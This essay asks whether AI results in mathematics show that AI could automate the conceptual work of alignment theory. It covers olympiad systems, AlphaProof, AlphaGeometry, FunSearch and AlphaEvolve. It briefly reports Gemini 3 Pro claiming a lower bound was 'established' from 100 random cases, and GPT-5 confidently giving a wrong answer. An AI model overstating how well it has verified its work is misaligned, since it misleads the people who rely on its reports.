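# AI contributions to mathematics as evidence about automating conceptual breakthroughs

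## What is a conceptual breakthrough in mathematics, and why does alignment research care?

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. Much of it is experimental work on existing systems. A smaller part, alignment theory, seeks definitions and theorems about when AI systems do what people intend, and some researchers think progress there depends on an idea that more labour will not produce. It is hard to test within alignment theory whether an AI system could supply such an idea, because researchers often have no agreed way to tell a good idea from one that only looks good. Mathematics is a better place to test whether AI can produce new ideas, because mathematical arguments are right or wrong, a computer can check many of them line by line, and a long written record shows what people had already thought of. Mint's *Two separate maths groups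 confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. According to the article, he found the proof with the company's AI model Claude, and the communities around the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct a day later.

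A conceptual breakthrough here means an advance that rests on a new idea, definition or question, where more work with known methods had not been enough. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating the alignment work that people can evaluate by experiment or by formal methods such as proof. He uses "conceptual research" to mean the alignment work that can't be checked in these ways, regardless of the skill it takes. He calls relativity a "giant conceptual breakthrough" but excludes it from this category because predictions and formal methods could test it. Mathematics can also involve deep ideas, and its results can be checked. This makes it a favourable case for machines and a weaker guide to whether they can automate work that lacks such checks.

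Research is labour-limited when it lacks skilled workers, and insight-limited when it lacks a key idea. How much machine labour would help depends on which is missing. Carlsmith is concerned with labour when he warns that AI may speed up the building of more capable systems while the work of making them safe still depends on slow and scarce humans. A LessWrong essay, *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*, emphasises ideas, although it allows that alignment may turn out to be more of an engineering problem. It also considers an awkward case for its claim, the abstract computers that Alan Turing defined in 1936. Someone who had heard the whole construction explained could reasonably have doubted its value until Turing did something with it. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper, disputes the assumption that alignment research will speed up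 as AI systems become more capable. In personal notes, David Demitri Africa reports the view that brute-force exploration partly replaces human intuition in machine learning, while theoretical computer science will automate more slowly because the step of abstracting a problem is hard to verify. If this second-hand opinion is right, whether a field is insight-limited depends partly on how easily someone can check a guess.

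### The inference from mathematics to alignment

The argument that leads from mathematical results to alignment has four steps:

1. AI systems have settled a certain mathematical problem.
2. Settling it needed insight, and not only more work with known methods.
3. Alignment theory lacks insight of the same kind.
4. So AI systems can supply the insight that alignment theory lacks.

Step 1 is a matter of record. It depends on whether the proof is correct, whether it proves the statement people had asked about, how much of the work people did, and how many attempts failed. Step 2 requires reading the proof, searching the literature for forerunners and consulting specialists. Solving a famous problem is not enough to establish it. Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, points out that a major conjecture may be solved by a new concept, a powerful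 extension of existing methods, or a computation that was previously out of reach. Klainerman, who works on the stability of black holes, doubts that AI can invent new theories, but his distinction doesn't depend on that doubt. Only a new concept clearly supports step 2. A solution by extension or computation would instead suggest that the problem had been insight-limited for people and labour-limited for machines.

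Step 3 is a claim about alignment theory, so evidence about it has to come from that field's open problems, not from theorems about prime numbers. Step 4 does not follow logically from the other three. A system that finds new ideas when a computer checks every attempt might not find them when the judges are people who work slowly and disagree. Evidence about step 4 has to come from how AI systems perform in fields without a reliable checker.

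### Terms

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect to be true but have not proved. A proof is a chain of deductions from axioms and established theorems to a statement. A counterexample is a case in which a general statement fails, and one is enough to refute the statement. A construction is an explicit mathematical object, such as a particular arrangement of points, that proves a bound or refutes a conjecture.

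A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Reinforcement learning trains the model further by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Mathematics suits this method because a verifier, any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate answer, can do the scoring. A harness is code that calls a language model many times and adds tools, checks and memory.

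Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) dates its introduction to 2013. A small piece of code called the kernel checks proofs using basic logical axioms. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written the kernel in several languages so that a bug in one version is unlikely to recur in another. A language model is statistical and can write a fluent proof of something false, but the kernel is designed to reject any argument with a gap.

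Formalizing a statement or proof means translating it into a language such as Lean. People can formalize a statement long before anyone can prove it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* describes adding a definition of the Riemann zeta function and a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The hypothesis is that every zero of the function, apart from the trivial ones at the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. Lean's kernel can confirm that a proof establishes this formal statement, but not that the statement matches what people meant or that anyone understands the proof.

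### How mathematicians recognise a new idea

Timothy Gowers, in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, sorts mathematicians into problem solvers and theory builders. Theory builders think the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, while problem solvers think the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most mathematicians see truth in both views and differ in which they prioritize. The distinction affects where to look for new ideas. Theory builders put theirs into definitions and very general theorems. In combinatorics, Gowers's own field, which deals largely with finite structures, the ideas are more often loose principles that nobody states precisely. One example is concentration of measure, the principle that a quantity that depends smoothly on many small variables is almost always close to its average. A new idea may therefore appear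 in the method of a proof without any new definition.

The division is rough, as Gowers admits. David Corfield (2007) urges care with the labels in *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, a blog post that borrows Gowers's title. John D. Cook's *Problem solvers and theory builders* quotes the book *Mathematics without Apologies* on Alexander Grothendieck and Robert Langlands, two of the most ambitious theory builders. According to the quoted passage, everything they built addressed specific problems with ancient roots.

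Gowers also shows how one might argue in advance that a problem needs a new idea. Take N points, join every pair by a line, and colour each line red or blue. The Ramsey number R(k) is the smallest N for which every colouring contains k points joined in a single colour. An easy argument gives R(k) ≤ 4^k:

- Start with 4^k points and pick one. At least half of the others join it in the same colour; keep those and discard the rest.
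- Repeat until there are 2k picked points. Each of them now has a single colour for all its lines to the points picked later.
- At least k of the 2k share that colour, and these k points are joined in it throughout.

For decades nobody could replace the 4 with a smaller constant. Gowers thought a clever trick for this one problem was very unlikely to work, because the existing argument is local, in that it throws away most of the points, while a better bound seemed to require an argument about the whole graph, and graph theory had no model for one. He concluded that a solution would almost certainly introduce a major new technique. Marcelo Campos, Simon Griffiths, Robert Morris and Julian Sahasrabudhe got below 4 in 2023. An explanation of what blocks the known methods, like the one Gowers gave, is much better evidence for step 2 than the age of a problem.

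William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics* suggests judging a breakthrough by whether its way of thinking gets reused, a test that works only in hindsight. He wrote the essay in reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) describes this context as often forgotten. Thurston rejects the picture in which mathematicians start from axioms, face a list of questions and search for deductions, because it doesn't explain where the questions come from and it measures success by theorems instead of by whether people come to think more clearly. A breakthrough, he writes, "usually represents a new way of thinking", and effective ways of thinking usually apply in more than one situation.

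His own career gave him two cases. As a young man he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a style that few outsiders could follow. Within a couple of years people were advising each other to stay out of the field, though Thurston thought that plenty of approachable questions remained. Later, working on three-dimensional spaces, he posted notes every couple of months to a list that grew to about 1,200 people, who ran seminars on them. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* quotes his later remark that revolutions in mathematics are few and *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019)

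 also gives the rest of it: they do not sustain themselves, and they depend heavily on the community of mathematicians.

In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to the needs of others. Their objection concerns how far mathematicians can relax rigour, and it does not undermine the test of reuse.

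### Six levels of originality

The scale below is this text's own device, not an established classification. The examples for the first four levels come from Gowers.

1. Retrieval means finding a result that was already in the literature. In a proof of 1971 Vitali Milman needed a sensible way to choose a slice of a high-dimensional body at random, and an existing theorem of Fritz John provided it.
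2. Application means using a known method on a problem that it fits. How many subsets of {1, …, n} can one choose so that any two differ in at least n/3 elements? Someone who knows the trick picks the subsets at random. A given pair fails with exponentially small probability, so the answer grows exponentially in n.
3. Recombination means joining known methods, often from distant fields, in a way not tried before. Milman was proving a theorem of Aryeh Dvoretzky: every symmetric convex body of high enough dimension has a slice, through its centre, that is almost an ellipsoid. He joined John's theorem to an inequality of Paul Lévy, which implies that a reasonably continuous function on a high-dimensional sphere is nearly constant over most of it. Before that, there seemed to be no reason to expect a random slice of an irregular body to be regular.
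4. A new device is a lemma, construction or inequality without known precedent, introduced inside a proof. To show that R(k) is at least 2^(k/2), Paul Erdős coloured each line by the toss of a coin. The chance that k given points are joined in one colour is 2 · 2^(−k(k−1)/2). Multiplied by the number of ways to choose k points out of N, this gives the expected number of single-coloured sets, which is below 1 when N = 2^(k/2). So some colouring has none, although the proof never exhibits it.
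5. A new framework is a body of definitions and theorems that changes how a whole class of problems is stated. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula with roots solves equations of degree five or higher. Évariste Galois then tied solvability to the symmetries of an equation's roots. As Klainerman observes, mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's proof, while Galois's framework transformed algebra.
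6. A new question opens a line of work that nobody was pursuing. Thurston conjectured that all three-dimensional spaces of a certain broad class have a particular geometric structure. This geometrization conjecture went against thirty years of trends in topology, and topologists needed time just to understand what it meant and why it was relevant.

The levels rank contributions by what is new in them, not by their difficulty or value. Milman's recombination was enormously influential because it introduced many mathematicians to concentration of measure. Descartes's geometry, another of Klainerman's examples, at first glance only reproved old theorems, but it changed the relation between geometry and algebra. A single proof can contain steps at several levels, as Milman's does, so the useful question is which step was decisive and who supplied it.

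The Riemann hypothesis is an example of a problem whose reputation doesn't tell us what level of breakthrough its solution will be. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in a March interview that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. A new type of mathematics would be a framework, but a new connection may be only a recombination, so even if the expectation is correct, someone has to read the proof to find out which it contains.

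### Where new ideas come from

*Computer Models of Creativity*, by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009), classifies ideas by the process that produces them. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when physicists compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity works within an accepted style of thinking and finds things that its rules already allowed. Transformational creativity changes one of the rules. Friedrich von Kekulé, for example, dropped the assumption that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms, which allowed benzene to be a ring and opened up a whole area of chemistry. Recombination is combinational, applications and many new devices are exploratory, and a new framework is usually transformational. Boden acknowledges that there is no sharp line between exploration and transformation, since even a trivial rule change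 permits something that was impossible before. Distinguishing a new device from a new framework takes the same kind of judgement. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, Boden recommends asking of an idea, "just how creative is it, and in just which way(s)?"

Boden also separates ideas that are new to whoever has them from ideas that no one has had before. An AI system that reinvents a forgotten proof shows ability but doesn't advance mathematics. If it repeats a proof from its training text, it shows little beyond recall. It can be difficult to tell the two cases apart.

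In 2009, Boden thought that combining ideas was the hardest kind of creativity for computers. Programs could easily produce combinations, but picking out the interesting ones took more knowledge than any program had. Language models have weakened that argument because they are trained on much of the written record. Klainerman's doubts are about the training objective, which people set. He grants that optimising a model towards such an objective can produce unexpected abilities within a prescribed space of possibilities, but he asks what objective would have led to the discovery of calculus or quantum mechanics.

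Boden's work suggests a partial answer. Programs that alter their own rules already existed when she wrote, and she considered the alterations relatively easy to make. She thought it was harder to state the values by which a program should choose among the results. A verifier supplies much of that standard for proofs, but there is no comparable procedure for definitions and questions. Mohammed Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), who tested AI systems on unpublished research problems in *First Proof Second Batch*, hold that finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving things. They restricted their test to proofs because they had no concrete proposal for measuring that ability in AI systems.

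## What does olympiad performance measure?

A mathematics contest tests the ability to prove things but leaves out most other parts of research. Someone else has chosen the question, stated it precisely and written out a solution before the contestant sees it. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which began in 1959, is the most prestigious such contest for school students. Contestants get six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and the markers look for a complete argument as well as the right answer. The problems are very hard, but their solutions need little beyond school mathematics.

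AI systems' olympiad scores rose from 28 points in 2024 to a claimed 42 in 2026. The early scores are too old to show what current systems can do, but they are still useful because the methods behind them reappear in later research results, and because people used them to make predictions that can now be tested.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced the first medal-level result. The result came from AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles only geometry. Google DeepMind published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains it step by step.

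AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a game. A position is Lean's list of the goals that remain, with the assumptions available for each. A move is a tactic, a short command that Lean either carries out or rejects. For example, a proof that every natural number is even or odd might start with the move "intro n", which replaces the general goal with the same goal for one arbitrary number n. Each move loses a point, so the shortest proof scores highest. If a move splits the goal into several parts, only the part with the longest proof counts toward the score.

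A neural network does two jobs in this game. It ranks the tactics worth trying in a given position, and it estimates how far the position is from a finished proof. A tree search then looks ahead:

1. The search follows a branch of moves to its end, favouring branches that look good or that it has rarely tried.
2. The network suggests new tactics there, and Lean runs them.
3. The network evaluates each position that results, and the search passes these estimates back up the branch.

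When a goal splits into parts, the search works first on the part that looks hardest, because the proof can't succeed without it.

The network trained first on ordinary text and code, then on Lean proofs written by people, and finally through reinforcement learning. This last stage needed far more formal problems than people had written, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems into some 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were inaccurate, but this mattered little because even a mistranslated problem is a definite statement to prove or disprove. Training concentrated on statements the system had not solved or had solved only sometimes, and every proof that Lean accepted was added to the training data.

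For the contest, people translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof worked in Lean on all of them except the geometry problem. AlphaGeometry 2 handled that one because, as Chen and Jiang explain, Lean's library had too little support for olympiad geometry. Where a problem asked for an unknown value, AlphaProof generated candidate answers and tried to prove or disprove each one. It also kept training during the contest. A language model generated variants of the target problem that were simpler, more general or based on slightly different assumptions, and AlphaProof trained on these until it proved the original. Mathematicians also try special cases when they are stuck, but AlphaProof could use this method only because Lean checked every attempt.

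AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with the geometry problem, these solutions earned 28 points, one point short of a gold medal. The systems solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. One solution took minutes and others took up to three days, far longer than students get.

### AlphaGeometry and the useful point

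Plane geometry suits a design that combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine applies known rules to the facts in the problem to derive new facts, such as equal angles or similar triangles. It often runs out of useful deductions before reaching the goal, because the rules relate only the points already in the figure. The language model then proposes an additional point, and the engine starts again with that point included. According to Chen and Jiang, the original AlphaGeometry trained on more than 100 million synthetic problems and solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems in a test.

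Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad shows how a well-chosen point can help with a proof. A triangle ABC has an inscribed circle with centre I. Points X and Y lie on side BC so that the line through X parallel to AC and the line through Y parallel to AB both touch the inscribed circle. The line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P, and K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB. The task is to prove that the angles KIL and XPY add up to 180°.

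AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI that makes AEB a right angle. Google DeepMind's outline uses E to find pairs of similar triangles, among them ALE and IPC. One way to complete a proof from there is this:

- Since AEB is a right angle, E lies on the circle with diameter AB, whose centre is L. So LA = LE, and the angle ALE is twice the angle ABE, which makes it equal to the triangle's angle at B.
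- P is equally far from I and C, a standard fact, and the angle IPC also equals the angle at B. So ALE and IPC are similar, and AL/IP = AE/IC.
- AIE and CXI are similar as well, because each has a right angle and an angle half as large as the triangle's angle at C. So AI/CX = AE/IC.
- Since IP = CP, it follows that AL/CP = AI/CX. The angles LAI and PCX are both half of the angle at A, so the triangles ALI and CPX are similar, and the angle AIL equals the angle CXP.
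- The same argument with B and C exchanged shows that the angle AIK equals the angle BYP. Together, AIL and AIK make up KIL, while CXP and BYP are the angles of the triangle XPY at X and Y. The third angle of that triangle is XPY, so KIL and XPY add up to 180°.

The surprising step is the choice of E, which isn't in the problem statement. Without it, the midpoint L has no obvious connection with any of the angles. Once E is chosen, the proof is fairly routine. Dropping a perpendicular from a corner of a triangle to an angle bisector is a familiar move in olympiad training, so the step counts as application on the six-level scale, not as a new device. AlphaGeometry 2 took 19 seconds to solve the problem once it had the formal statement. A machine that tests candidate points quickly can easily find a step that looks inspired to a reader, so surprise alone is weak evidence that a problem needed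 a new idea.

Timothy Gowers, who marked the 2024 solutions with Joseph Myers, nevertheless said that finding such a "non-obvious construction" was well beyond what he had thought was the state of the art.

### From Lean to ordinary language

In July 2025 two companies claimed gold-medal scores, which Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025) described as the first by AI systems. Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, for 35 points, within the contest's time limits. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean.

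*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that Google's score was officially certified, while former IMO medallists marked OpenAI's proofs. Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* explains that OpenAI had not formally entered. Its model used a large amount of computing power to explore many lines of reasoning at once, and the company did not disclose the cost.

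Giving up Lean also meant losing its guarantee that a proof is correct. AlphaProof could discard a faulty proof automatically, whereas a system that writes prose has to judge its own arguments or rely on another model to do so. Even so, the harness in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) also solved five problems by having publicly available models criticise and revise their own proofs. The system in *Aristotle* (2025) solved five as well, producing formally verified proofs from statements that people had translated by hand. All these systems missed Problem 6, despite their different designs.

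### Why Problem 6 resisted

The problem concerns a 2025 by 2025 grid of squares. Someone places rectangular tiles on it, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. What is the smallest possible number of tiles?

If the uncovered squares run along the diagonal, a grid of side n needs 2n − 2 tiles, or 4,048 when n is 2025. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Vibe Reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-5 confidently gave this answer when they asked it to solve the problem unaided. The correct answer is 2,112, because the minimum is n + 2√n − 3 when n is a perfect square, and 2025 = 45².

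Trying small grids is misleading here, though it is usually good advice. For n from 2 to 8, the minimum number of tiles is 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 and 11. GPT-5 fitted the formula (3n − 1)/2, rounded down, which matches all seven values. At n = 9 the formula gives 13, but 12 tiles are enough. For the grid in the problem it gives 3,037, which is far too many. An exhaustive search becomes impractical at around n = 16, so a program can gather only a few data points. The pattern is clearest in those where n is a perfect square.

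A solution must also prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. The proof uses a set of covered squares chosen so that the rectangle spanned by any two of them contains an uncovered square. No tile can then cover two of the chosen squares, so there are at least as many tiles as chosen squares. Choosing one square next to each uncovered square gives n squares. Let a and b be the lengths of the longest rising and longest falling sequences of uncovered squares, read from left to right. A theorem of Paul Erdős and George Szekeres implies that a times b is at least n, so a + b is at least 2√n. Choosing extra squares along these two sequences brings the total to at least n + 2√n − 3.

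Wu and colleagues eventually obtained the answer from GPT-5 and a proof from Gemini 3 Pro. They argue that the models already had the necessary knowledge and lacked only the judgement to know when to use it. Their evidence is mixed. Most of their prompts were generic, such as an instruction to check a formula with code. But one pointed out that 2025 is a perfect square and suggested looking at n = 4, 9, 16 and 25, which is close to the key to the answer. In the condensed exchange they print, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the lower bound was established after its method had worked for 98 of 100 random arrangements, although such a bound has to hold for every arrangement. Wu and colleagues rely on the proof's agreement with a published human solution. Such solutions had been public for months by then, which makes the experiment weaker evidence of independent discovery.

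The problem stayed difficult for models working alone. *ComBench* (2026), a paper published in June that presents 100 olympiad combinatorics problems, reports that none of the models it evaluated solved the problem.

### The 2026 scores

A month later, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each claimed full marks on a new IMO paper, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants reached that score of 42 points. Companies received the problems after the students had finished and had to submit within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said the IMO's organisers marked its solutions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) adds that the rules barred people from giving hints, editing answers or choosing between several solutions, and that this marking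 was separate from the students' competition. Neither report quotes the organisers confirming the two scores.

The chip company NVIDIA gave a much fuller account of a system that scored lower. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system based on the company's Nemotron 3 Ultra model that received 30 points from official IMO graders, one above the gold threshold. For each problem, three versions of the model wrote 384 attempted proofs. Two of the versions then judged every attempt eight times each, and the system accepted a proof only if they found it complete and correct all 16 times. If no proof passed, the models revised the best attempts and the process began again. The full run used about 4,800 GPU hours and generated 2.3 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

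The system got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Its own verifiers estimated the total at about 32, as did a separate panel of models after the contest. Both gave the two failed proofs credit that the official graders withheld. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that models share a blind spot when verifying proofs.

In the same month, the investor Deedy Das reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI had all scored 42 points in tests he ran himself. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that agents based on Anthropic's Claude marked the solutions. The scores may well be right, but they are weaker evidence than marks from human graders.

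| Year | System | Points | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Gowers and Myers, under IMO rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Official |
| 2025 | Experimental OpenAI model | 35 | Three former medallists |
| 2026 | NVIDIA's Nemotron system | 30 | Official |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 each, by the companies' account | The organisers, by Xiaohongshu's account |

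Scores from different years are not directly comparable because the problems change. A gold medal required 35 points in 2025 and 29 in 2024 and 2026. Once several systems can reach the maximum score of 42, the contest no longer shows which is best or how fast any of them is improving.

### What a contestant is spared

An IMO score measures how well a system finds a short proof that someone has already found. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) counted the words and symbols in published human solutions to the 2025 problems, and the longest, for Problem 6, had 639. Contestants also know that every problem has a short solution that students can find in an afternoon using standard tools, which helps them decide when to persist and which theories to ignore.

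A mathematician working on an open conjecture doesn't know whether it is true, or whether its proof needs definitions that nobody has made. Much of the skill in research is judging whether a promising approach will work before spending a year on it. AlphaProof's training included part of this uncertainty, since it had to work out which of its 80 million statements were true, but it never had to decide which were worth proving. Chen and Jiang describe olympiad mathematics as a closed world, where Lean's library already contains all the necessary concepts, and observe that research involves defining new ones.

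An olympiad solution can still be creative in one of Margaret Boden's senses, because its key idea may be new to whoever has it. The idea is unlikely to be new to mathematics, because the people who set the problem already had a solution. A perfect score therefore does not establish whether a system can reach the top levels of the originality scale.

### Did the scores predict research results?

The methods that had worked on contest problems carried over to some open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts that within six months of the 2025 contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had produced proofs for several problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Aristotle had formalized them. Gemini Deep Think became the core of Aletheia, a Google system that works on research problems by repeatedly generating, checking and revising its arguments.

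The first open problems that AI solved were the ones most like contest problems. The *Notes* call them low-hanging fruit. One of them, number 397 in a public list of Erdős's problems, turned out to be a question from the 2012 test China used to select its olympiad team. High contest scores were also a poor guide to performance on harder material. When Asharq Al-Awsat reported the full marks of July 2026, it cited a recent study in which every model tested scored below 10% on 25 private research problems. The link between contest and research performance also need not be causal, because companies with large models and plenty of computing power could expect to improve at both.

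The sceptics' record is mixed too. *AlphaProof and the IMO*, an essay written before the 2025 contest, said that anything people would consider creative was still out of reach, though AlphaProof might still surprise. In late 2025 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI systems had never told mathematicians anything interesting they didn't already know. He was still waiting for a computer to prove a theorem that no human could. In the same article Terence Tao predicted that AI would soon settle very many conjectures, perhaps including a few famous ones. Levent Alpöge's announcement about the Riemann hypothesis came about a year later. However much Claude turns out to have contributed to that proof, Tao's forecast has held up better than an expectation that contest ability would stay within contests.

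A narrower objection has lasted. LocalCharts' *The Age of Proofs is over*, a response to AlphaProof's silver medal, adds in the rest of its title that "the Time of the Definition has come". It opens with a passage in which the mathematician Yuri Manin says that the precision of mathematics lies first of all in its definitions, and that even rigorous proof is secondary. No IMO result is evidence for or against this view, because no contestant, human or machine, has ever earned points for a good definition that the problem did not need.

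## What can a search over programs discover?

Many open problems in mathematics involve constructing the largest, smallest or densest object of some kind. Even when the best answer is unknown, a program can often measure how good a candidate is, and a search can use that measurement to find better ones. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, introduced in 2023, works this way. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues present its results in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* as the first discoveries made on established open problems using a language model.

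### The FunSearch loop

FunSearch looks for a program that builds the object, not for the object itself. People write most of the program, called the skeleton, and leave one function for a language model to rewrite. The search then runs as follows:

1. People supply a scoring program, the skeleton and a trivial first version of the function. Several separate populations of programs, called islands, each start with a copy.
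2. FunSearch picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favouring high scores and short code.
3. It gives the model both versions of the function, the weaker one first, followed by the heading of a third version. The model writes the rest.
4. The scoring program runs the result. FunSearch discards code that crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid object, and adds the rest to the island.
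5. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest. It restarts each of them with the top program from a surviving island.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the model has written around a million functions.

The draw in step 2 favors high-scoring programs but keeps some variety. Programs whose scores match on every test input form a cluster, and the chance of choosing a cluster with score s is proportional to exp(s/T). A high "temperature" T makes the choice nearly random, while a low T makes the draw pick mostly the highest-scoring clusters. T falls as the island fills with programs and periodically resets to its starting value.

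The search uses islands because a population can get stuck when no small change improves its best program. Codey, the code-writing model, doesn't learn during the search, so all the progress accumulates in the stored programs.

Searching over programs favours objects with a pattern, because a patterned object has a short description. One object that FunSearch found contains more than 200,000 vectors, but a few lines of code generate it.

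### Cap sets

A cap set is a collection of vectors, or lists of n digits that are each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. Three such digits add up to a multiple of 3 exactly when they are all the same or all different. The card game Set uses the same rule. Its cards, as Scientific American describes, vary in shape, colour, shading and number of symbols, and each feature has three possible values. A cap set with n = 4 is therefore a layout of cards that contains no winning trio, and the largest has 20 cards.

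For n = 2, the nine vectors form a 3 by 3 grid. The vectors 00, 01, 10 and 11 are a cap set of size 4. A cap set of size 5 is impossible. No row could contain three of its members, so the rows would contain two, two and one. The member that is alone in its row lies on three other lines, which together cover the other two rows. The other four members would lie on these three lines, so two of them would share a line with the lone member, and those three would add up to zero.

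The FunSearch skeleton for this problem assigns each vector a priority, goes through the vectors from highest to lowest, and keeps each one that doesn't complete a forbidden trio. Any priorities produce a valid cap set, so the model only has to write the priority function. If all priorities are equal and the program takes the vectors in dictionary order, it keeps exactly those made of 0s and 1s, which gives 2⁸ = 256 vectors in dimension 8. The previous record was 496, which mathematicians had reached by combining smaller cap sets in a complicated way. FunSearch found a priority function that gives 512, though only 4 of 140 runs succeeded.

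Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the program. It checked whether certain positions, counted from the two ends of the vector, held the same digit. This led them to an explicit description of the cap set as four batches of 128 vectors. The first batch, for example, comes from the 256 vectors without a zero. It contains those in which at least two of three specific pairs of positions hold the same digit. The construction strikingly resembles the Hill cap, a known cap set of size 112 that is the largest possible in dimension 6.

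Reading a program helped even more with a related problem, finding how fast the largest cap set grows with n. If its size is c(n), the capacity C is the supremum of c(n)^(1/n), so the size grows roughly like Cⁿ. Lower bounds on C come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers noticed that its program treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and they confirmed that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They then searched the much smaller space of sets with this kind of symmetry and reached 2.2202. Most of the improvement therefore came after people found a pattern in the output. The total improvement was the largest in 20 years, but the best upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

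### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve (2025), Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, keeps the loop but removes many of its restrictions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares the two systems. AlphaEvolve can rewrite a whole file of several hundred lines, while FunSearch evolves a single function of 10 to 20. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples rather than millions, and it benefits from the best models, whereas FunSearch gains nothing from a larger one. Users can also give AlphaEvolve advice in ordinary language.

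One of AlphaEvolve's first results was a faster way to multiply matrices, which are tables of numbers. The obvious method for two 2×2 matrices uses eight multiplications, but Volker Strassen showed in 1969 that seven are enough. Treating a 4×4 matrix as a 2×2 arrangement of blocks and applying his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that uses 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaTensor (2022), had also found faster ways to multiply matrices, but it was a specialised system that used reinforcement learning, whereas AlphaEvolve is general. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists AlphaEvolve's matrix result beside an improvement in sphere packing, an unrelated area.

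Georgiev and colleagues, who include Terence Tao, mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode, where the programs it evolves are search methods. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and it receives the score of the object it reaches. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast search through millions of candidates. The winning program may be hard to interpret, but people can still study the object it found. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve must write a program that works for every size of a problem, and the program's score is an average over many sizes.

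### Results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and reported the failures as well as the successes. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. These are some of the improvements, with the help that people provided:

| Quantity | Best before | AlphaEvolve | Human contribution |
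|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres that can touch an equal central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 | A penalty for overlapping spheres |
| Points in a 64 by 64 grid with no isosceles triangle (higher is better) | 110 | 112 | Advice about symmetry and where the points should lie |
| Difference basis ratio (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | Code for a classical construction |
| Autocorrelation constant (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 | A known optimisation method |
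| Sum–difference exponent (higher is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | An inequality that turns a finite set into a bound |

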